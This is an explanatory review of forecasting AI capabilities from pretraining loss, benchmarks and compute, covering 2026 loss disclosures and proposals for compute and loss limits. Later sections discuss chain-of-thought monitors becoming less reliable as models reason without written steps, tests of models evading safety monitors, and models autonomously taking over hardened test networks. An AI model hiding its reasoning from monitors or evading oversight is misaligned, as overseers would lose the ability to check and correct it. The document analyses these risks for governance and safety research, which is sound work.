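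Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with scores from 2026, because they gave all the models the same tests. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained models exceed, rather than an average trend. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 83 percent for following instructions (IFEval), 54 percent for hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and 42 percent for difficult science questions (GPQA).

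They first fitted the curves to models from one period between 2022 and March 2025 and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. They then tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks, but newer models clearly exceeded the mathematics curve. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

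The stability on the other benchmarks is less impressive when compared with a flat line that ignores compute. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, while the flat line missed by only 3.6. Zhang and colleagues also tested one period's curve on the next period's models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Their results therefore show that a curve can stay valid for newer models within that range, but not that it can predict models trained with much more compute.

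In Zhang and colleagues' own data, the first three components explained about 95 percent of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third generally rose too, though less regularly. If Zhang and colleagues' result holds more widely, we can predict from compute how capable a model will be overall, but not what it will be unusually good at.

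### Practice, shared data and new methods

Observational laws treat benchmark scores as signs of an underlying ability, but developers can raise scores by training models on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models from before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After every model received the same fine-tuning on questions like those in each benchmark, the differences shrank to half a point.

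Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities of complete answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple-choice items, the newer models showed an advantage similar to the one on MMLU.

The benchmarks Ruan and colleagues used to build their components include MMLU and GSM8K. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 7 of Model C's knowledge points and 19 of its mathematics points came from practice that didn't help with the new task. Without those points, its component would be 83 instead of 100, and the forecast would fall from 38 to 19 percent. Giving all models the same practice before testing them would reduce this problem, but outsiders can't freely fine-tune most frontier models.

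Another weakness is that the models are not independent. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on code, and many of the thousands of models that Zhang and colleagues studied share a base model. Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to models trained with less compute and forecast those trained with more, so the forecast models often had smaller relatives in the fit. Most families also learn from much the same public web text, which may partly explain why their abilities rise together. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at much lower compute than other families, but their scores then rose more slowly.

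New training methods can change the trend for all developers. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Looking back, they dated the acceleration to about April 2024, when the yearly rise in the index went from 0.35 to 0.69. In their tests on simulated data, the index usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration.

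### What a forecaster needs beforehand

The methods differ in what they require about the new model:

| Method | Information about the new model | Usable before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Its scores on the basic benchmarks | No |
| Sloth | Its planned size and training text, and the scores of a smaller model from its family | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Its scores on at least four benchmarks, or a trend in the index | Only from the trend |
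| Pimpale and colleagues | Its release date | Yes, but not for a particular run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its planned pretraining compute | Yes, within the range already observed |

All of them also need results on the target task from existing models, some of which must score above chance. Testing more models can help, because a larger collection is more likely to include a few that have just begun to succeed. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while random selections did much worse. Testing more models or choosing them carefully does not provide a curve for an ability that no model has yet shown.

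None of these five methods uses a measured loss. Ruan and colleagues' method and the Epoch Capabilities Index don't need a model's size or compute either, so they work even for closed models whose developers publish only scores. But loss is what developers can forecast most accurately, and these methods don't use that forecast. Knowing a planned model's loss to within one percent would not improve any of their predictions unless someone also measured how loss relates to the capability components.

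## Capability gained after pretraining

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the previously undisclosed pretraining losses of their models. Some of these models have almost the same loss but very different scores on a capability index. The loss measures only the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything the developer adds later.

According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools) lets the model apply it.

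### How ability rises while the loss stays the same

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. A typical version has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A checker, such as a set of software tests, marks each one right or wrong.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.
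4. The process repeats over many problems.

Suppose a base model uses a successful approach in 5 percent of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90 percent. The approach becomes 18 times as probable, which lowers the total loss on a solution that uses it by 2.9 nats. Over a solution of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.003 nats per token, about the same as the variation that Ajroldi and colleagues measured between runs with different random seeds. The improvement would therefore barely be visible even if the loss were measured only on such solutions.

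Longer reasoning helps because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, and writing out intermediate steps lets it spread a calculation over many tokens and build on earlier results. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for chain-of-thought prompting show how large the benefit can be. However, OpenAI found that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This is presumably because much of the uncertainty in text is about things that reasoning can't settle, such as what a programmer will call a variable.

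Tools let a model run code, read the error message and try again. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, changing the harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems, while the model and its loss stayed the same.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. The experiments on combining skills gave conflicting results. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, developers could sample the base model thousands of times, as Hu and colleagues did, to predict which abilities it will bring out. Sampling would miss any abilities that reinforcement learning creates.

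### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for improvements made after pretraining. This measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement on a benchmark. They surveyed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work), choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5-fold, and some more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

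Hoffmann's formula can roughly convert these factors into reductions in loss. For a model with Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 nats, five times as much compute would lower the loss by about 0.05 nats, and 20 times as much by about 0.09. A model with a 20-fold gain therefore performs on that benchmark as if its loss were about 0.09 nats lower.

The gain depends on the task, so it can't be given as a single figure for a model. The fine-tuning that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to lower the compute threshold on MMLU had the same effect on that test as multiplying pretraining compute by about 23. Practice with multiple-choice questions would do little, however, to improve a model's ability to write software. Some gains can't be expressed as extra compute at all, because no amount of pretraining would have the same effect. For example, a search tool can find this morning's news, which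 a larger base model can't know. Davidson and colleagues' survey predates the reasoning models that developers began to release in 2024, so its factors are a poor guide to current post-training.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows during this stage. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) They fitted an S-shaped curve:

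R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate on held-out problems after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute.
- R0 is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the training approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible improvement.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 70 percent, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 50 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 66 percent after 100,000 and just under 70 percent after a million. The second tenfold increase adds less than 4 points, compared with 16 for the first, and the developer would need a better recipe or a better base model to improve much further.

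Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the reinforcement learning recipe change the ceiling on performance, while many others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. With a stable recipe, they successfully extrapolated the performance curve of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. This is an advance in forecasting, but the method needs data from the early part of a reinforcement learning run, and it predicts success on problems like those in training, not abilities in general.

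The formula has no term for pretraining loss. Both R0 and A presumably depend on the base model, but nobody can yet calculate them from its loss. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan et al., 2025) provides some evidence of a connection. In its experiments on mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from one family, larger models learned more from the same amount of reinforcement learning, although this advantage appeared to level off with size. A lower pretraining loss may therefore make later training more effective, but it doesn't determine how much of that training a developer does.

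### The two loss curves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the losses of the company's base models on held-out code from its own codebase. It gives them as log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

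The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists many of the individual values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For OpenAI's models, the values are:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
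| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-4's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to about 2.1. This difference adds up over a passage. A fall of 0.15 nats per token makes an exact 100-token passage of typical code about 3 million times as probable.

OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. It expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another rapid series of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

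Anthropic's values are:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
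| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measured their losses separately and on different text, so the levels of the two curves can't be compared. Anthropic's 0.225 does not mean that its model predicts text better than OpenAI's at 0.732. The index scores are on one scale, but the comparison favours Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

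### Equal loss and unequal scores

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year on its own index. At that rate, a 15.5-point gain would have taken about two and a half years, but OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o. The later reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss only 0.002 nats lower.

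A model can also score lower than another despite having a lower loss. GPT-4.5, a large model without o3's training in extended reasoning, has a loss 0.026 nats below o3's but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan uses these cases to argue that a limit based only on loss would stop the weaker model first.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Opus 5.5 also scores 1.6 points higher than the internal model from August despite a higher loss, though that difference is small enough to be noise, unlike the gap between GPT-4o and o1. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, so the reasoning models' scores don't depend much on the version of the index.

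These examples show that loss does not determine a finished model's ability, because differences in post-training can easily outweigh it. Lower loss still seems to help when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, with a loss 0.028 nats lower, scores 10 points higher. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were post-trained as part of the same group of models, and Fable 5.2 has both the lower loss and the higher score.

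The size of the benefit also varies. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141 nats and the score rose by 27 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the score had risen by almost as much with hardly any change in loss. A curve of score against loss fitted to OpenAI's models up to o3 would have been nearly vertical, and so useless for predicting the next model's score.

### Separating the two contributions

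Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much reasoning models improve over time when perplexity stays the same. The analysis covers 19 models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the base models' losses on text newer than their training data, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

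index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was about 52 percent of the overall rate (35 to 75 percent). The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores.

Post-training probably does not account for the whole 52 percent, because the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time at a given loss, including longer reasoning and changes in the pretraining data. For instance, a base model trained on more worked solutions might respond better to reinforcement learning without predicting general text any better. The estimate is also less stable for subsets of the models, such as those from a single laboratory. Ivanov does not know whether it applies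 to closed frontier models, whose developers may spend much more on post-training.

### A sudden acceleration in loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss curve for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. It fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the acceleration is about 4 to 10 times.

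A straight line only roughly fits the loss before 2026, because much of the decline came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 nats a year.

**Delayed pretraining gains.** In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum commenter argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The evidence includes a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a base model called Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of research. On this account, once OpenAI fixed its problems, it could apply all of that research at once and use previously unneeded computing capacity. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened,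 but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. This rough doubling may overstate the change because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. If an industry-wide cause were responsible for OpenAI's acceleration, we might expect Anthropic's to be larger than this.

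**AI-assisted research.** AI models may have helped researchers find better training methods, but this is difficult to check from outside. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. AI assistance remains a possible cause, but so does hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named as a major factor.

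The same comment estimates from an OpenAI graph that spending on AI models by the company's researchers who use them most doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 per researcher per day. The loss had begun to fall faster months earlier, so heavy AI use may have helped to sustain the acceleration, but something else probably started it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. One possible problem is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer put 3 percent more text into each token and OpenAI did not correct for this, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss about 0.03 nats higher. Progress in 2024 would then look smaller than it was. But the 2024 tokenizer change could hardly explain a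 break in the curve in 2026.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's newer models trained on more code and therefore improved more on code than on other text. Ivanov's results make this less likely to matter, because losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated and gave similar estimates. But those results came from other developers' models, and none of the text came from a private codebase like OpenAI's.

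The choice of explanation changes the forecast. If the loss of released models keeps falling by 0.156 nats a year, it will reach 0.69 in spring 2027, about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. At the average rate since GPT-4, it would reach that level in the second half of 2028.

### No matching break in the capability index

METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心. The index had accelerated earlier, in about April 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

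The scores of OpenAI's models also rose faster when loss was flat. They rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and by about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although almost all of the fall in loss came in the second period. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they make it hard to use loss as a measure of how fast capability is improving.

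There are several possible reasons for the mismatch:

- **Gains from post-training may have slowed as pretraining improved.** The two could then add up to a fairly straight line. The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' formula makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed at OpenAI.
- **The index follows the best model from any developer.** If OpenAI was catching up after a delay, its loss could fall quickly without moving the industry's frontier as much.
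- **Post-training takes time to catch up.** Developers may need several months to adapt their reinforcement learning to a much better base model.
- **The scale may hide an acceleration.** A statistical model determines the spacing of the index, and a gain of 10 points need not mean the same improvement at 130 as at 170. The comment by dprkay suggests that the index may also tend towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, or developers train models in response to benchmarks.

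Anthropic's version of the index, however, bends upward in 2026. When dprkay refitted METR's plot of it, allowing for a single jump at the Mythos models, the slope after the jump was still about 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. The error bars are large, and dprkay accepts that the change could be noise.

### Loss as the underlying driver

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. On this view, reinforcement learning and tools determine how much of a base model's potential people can use, and loss is the best measure of that potential. A low score for GPT-4.5 does not contradict this view, because GPT-4.5 had not received the training that o3 had. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same reinforcement learning.

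Some of the evidence fits this view. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Ivanov's results leave roughly half of the progress in open reasoning models to be explained by improvements in loss. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This is especially relevant because a finished model that doesn't write out its reasoning loses much of the help it gets from extended reasoning.

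But a base model's potential is hard to observe separately from the methods that bring it out, because it depends on future reinforcement learning and harnesses as well as on the model's parameters. A model may look limited until someone invents a better method. Before reasoning models, nobody could have known from a loss of 0.904 that a model like GPT-4o could become one like o1. To test Pachocki's claim properly, a developer would have to apply the same post-training to several base models with different losses, using enough compute for each to approach its best possible performance, and then compare them.

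Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a different objection, quoted by thezvi, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to major mathematical results only after the results existed. That link also doesn't account for how the models produced them. The Navier–Stokes solution came from thousands of agents, so it depended on the harness and on a great deal of computation after training. Nobody knows whether a model with a loss of 0.80 could have found it with more agents, or whether a model with a loss of 0.76 could have found it with only one.

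OpenAI did make its forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "transformative capabilities" is vague. To answer Yudkowsky's objection, OpenAI would need to name particular tasks that its models can't yet do, and say how much post-training, reasoning and tool use it is assuming.

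## Foreseeing dangerous capabilities before a training run

Before a large training run, a developer has to decide whether to go ahead, which safeguards to build, and how tightly to guard the finished model. Good safeguards can take months to prepare, so a safety team or regulator would like to know in advance which dangerous abilities the model will have, how strong they will be and when they will appear. Current laws require much less, using the amount of training compute, which developers know before the run, as a substitute for this information.

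### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act each impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold:

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
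| SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks | Model report no later than release; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |

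The EU and California count compute used in later training as well as pretraining. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold.

Developers plan their compute in advance, so the EU notice can arrive before training begins, but it shows only that the model will be large. None of the three laws requires a developer to predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

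### Promises to forecast

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a forecast. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. But the code sets no standard of accuracy, and a company can estimate a date without predicting anything about a particular run.

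Company frameworks have relied more on frequent testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) included plans to forecast risks so that work on safeguards could begin early. Anthropic's 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next full round of testing. That round was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Both companies have since revised these documents.

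A testing schedule like this works only if an ability can't go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds. Ruan and colleagues' curve for three-digit subtraction implies that a fourfold increase in compute can raise a score from 10 to about 77 percent. If a dangerous ability improved as steeply, tests could show little cause for concern in one round and a model that usually succeeds in the next.

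### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and that this scrutiny should determine which safeguards the model needs. This filter can tolerate false alarms, since a harmless model above the threshold only creates some extra work for its developer. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a much bigger problem.

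Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects such misses. Smaller models often outperform older ones many times their size because of better data and post-training, and the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Setting a fixed threshold also requires knowing which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy and want regulators to update the thresholds, so they and Hooker disagree mainly about whether compute thresholds miss too much to be a useful filter.

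Recent disclosures from Anthropic strengthen Hooker's case. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). These models would therefore fall below the California and New York thresholds, though probably not all below the EU's.

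The disclosure doesn't show that the thresholds miss the most dangerous models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer training methods could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. If so, better methods would have reduced the compute needed for such a model to the threshold within a year. Falling compute requirements also worry backslashN because proposed international agreements would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and a project that needs less compute is easier to hide.

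### OpenAI's proposed limits on loss

Loss reflects improvements in training methods that a count of FLOP leaves out. thezvi quotes a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who considers loss a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. Pachocki proposes that developers use it to set common limits, roughly as follows:

1. Developers agree on a shared measure of progress, based on loss and other measurements.
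2. They set a first limit and promise not to cross it.
3. They specify what they must achieve before going further, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.
4. Once they have achieved it, they move to the next limit.

A developer would usually know before a run whether it would cross the limit, because scaling laws can forecast loss to within about 1 percent in good cases. At a loss of 0.70, an error of 1 percent is 0.007 nats, or about 16 days of progress at the rate METR estimated for OpenAI in 2026.

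The limit is better understood as a precaution, since it would not identify a particular danger. Developers would stop training when they could no longer monitor their models, whatever those models could do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as admitting that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not yet be testing for them.

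As pretraining loss falls, models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps, which could make chain-of-thought monitors less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. This control could also make monitors less reliable, but it has no direct link to pretraining loss. A limit on loss could therefore help to preserve monitoring without fully protecting it.

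Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with a broader proposal, under which limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't specify a first limit either, nor did they say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

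### Four conceded weaknesses

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes:

- **Loss is hard to compare between companies.** Davidmanheim warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit, because its tokenizer produces more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that developers could easily adjust for this.
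- **Loss is detached from tests that people can act on.** A loss of 0.70 does not tell a security team which attack to prepare for.
- **Progress outside pretraining doesn't count.** A company could stay at the limit while its models improved through reinforcement learning and better tools.
- **Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.** If the irreducible loss were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the reducible loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 13 percent.

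Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared dataset. They are not very concerned about the second and fourth either, because those mainly affect when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now. They worry more about the third, because existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger models despite a limit on loss.

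### Anthropic's objections and the case for a limit

Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A limit could also encourage companies to pretrain smaller models and use more reinforcement learning on them, which might be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to develop better training methods.

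Kaplan instead proposes a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures account for the effects of post-training, but a developer can't use the first two until the model exists. The plan would therefore give a fuller picture of a finished model than a loss limit would, but a loss limit could stop a run before it starts.

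Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could game measures based on loss. In their extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Less obviously, a developer could raise the loss on one token in a thousand by 30 nats. The average loss would then rise by 0.03, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's measure. Auditors would probably catch something so crude, but they would need access to the training data and code. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming if a company changes its tokenizer or training objective for other reasons.

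Another problem is that companies could keep inventing better training methods while a limit is in force. They could then catch up quickly once it ends, and a thief or a less cautious competitor could use the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict work on new pretraining methods as well. They support the proposal even in its simple form, because it would gain some time and give developers a standard to improve, but they think other ways of slowing down AI are better.

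Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open reasoning models also apply to the most advanced closed models. The actual effect could be smaller, or it could exceed this estimate if gains from post-training eventually stop without better base models.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone could soon obtain strong evidence that it was safe to resume, and would rather cap compute or delay deployment. This objection applies to most conditional limits, including those based on capability tests.

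### Five tests for a warning

Limits on compute or loss can slow development without predicting any particular danger. A warning about a specific danger has to do more. To be useful before a run, it should pass five tests:

1. It names the capability precisely enough for someone to check whether it has appeared.
2. It comes before the run, early enough to change the plan.
3. Its error is known from earlier forecasts of the same kind.
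4. It covers post-training, including longer reasoning, tools and teams of agents.
5. It survives a change of training data, since developers often change the mixture between models.

The methods in the earlier sections compare as follows:

| Method | Names the capability | Before the run | Known error | Covers post-training | Survives new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws for loss | No | Yes | Yes, for loss | No | No |
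| Quantization model and skill graphs | In principle | In principle | No | No | In principle |
| Two-step benchmark forecasts | Yes | Yes | For some tests | Rarely | Only after refitting |
| Loss on text from one domain | Only the domain | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Direct Approach | Only broadly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Observational scaling laws | Yes | Some versions | Partly | Yes | Partly |

"In principle" means that the theory could pass if someone measured the skill frequencies and prerequisites it requires. Nobody has done that for a dangerous ability. Two-step forecasts and observational laws can predict a specific capability only if some existing models already show measurable progress on it.

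### The 2026 jump in cyber ability

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Its practical improvement at finding flaws was less clear.

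By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and planted no weakness for them to find, and both models had to do original security research.

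Loss would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the first jump. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 nats a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only about 0.016 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. OpenAI's loss fell unusually fast in 2026. A forecaster could have used that to predict that the next models would be much stronger in general, but not that they could take over a hardened network. According to Stanciuc, Pachocki links an earlier fall in loss to expert-level cybersecurity, but he drew that connection afterwards.

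The theories of skill learning could have explained why a sudden jump was possible. To predict when it would happen, a forecaster would also have needed a way to account for reinforcement learning and measurements of the skills involved, which nobody has made. Forecasting is harder still because "cyber ability" includes both finding flaws and exploiting them, and Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in only one of the two.

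Held-out loss on code is more relevant to cyberattacks. A forecaster could have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would be better at predicting code, but would have had no tested way to convert that improvement into a probability of completing an attack. Even loss on only the crucial tokens of security fixes wouldn't have measured the model's ability to choose a target, try different approaches and recover from mistakes.

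The Direct Approach would have given only an upper bound on the compute needed, and that bound could be far too high to serve as a warning.

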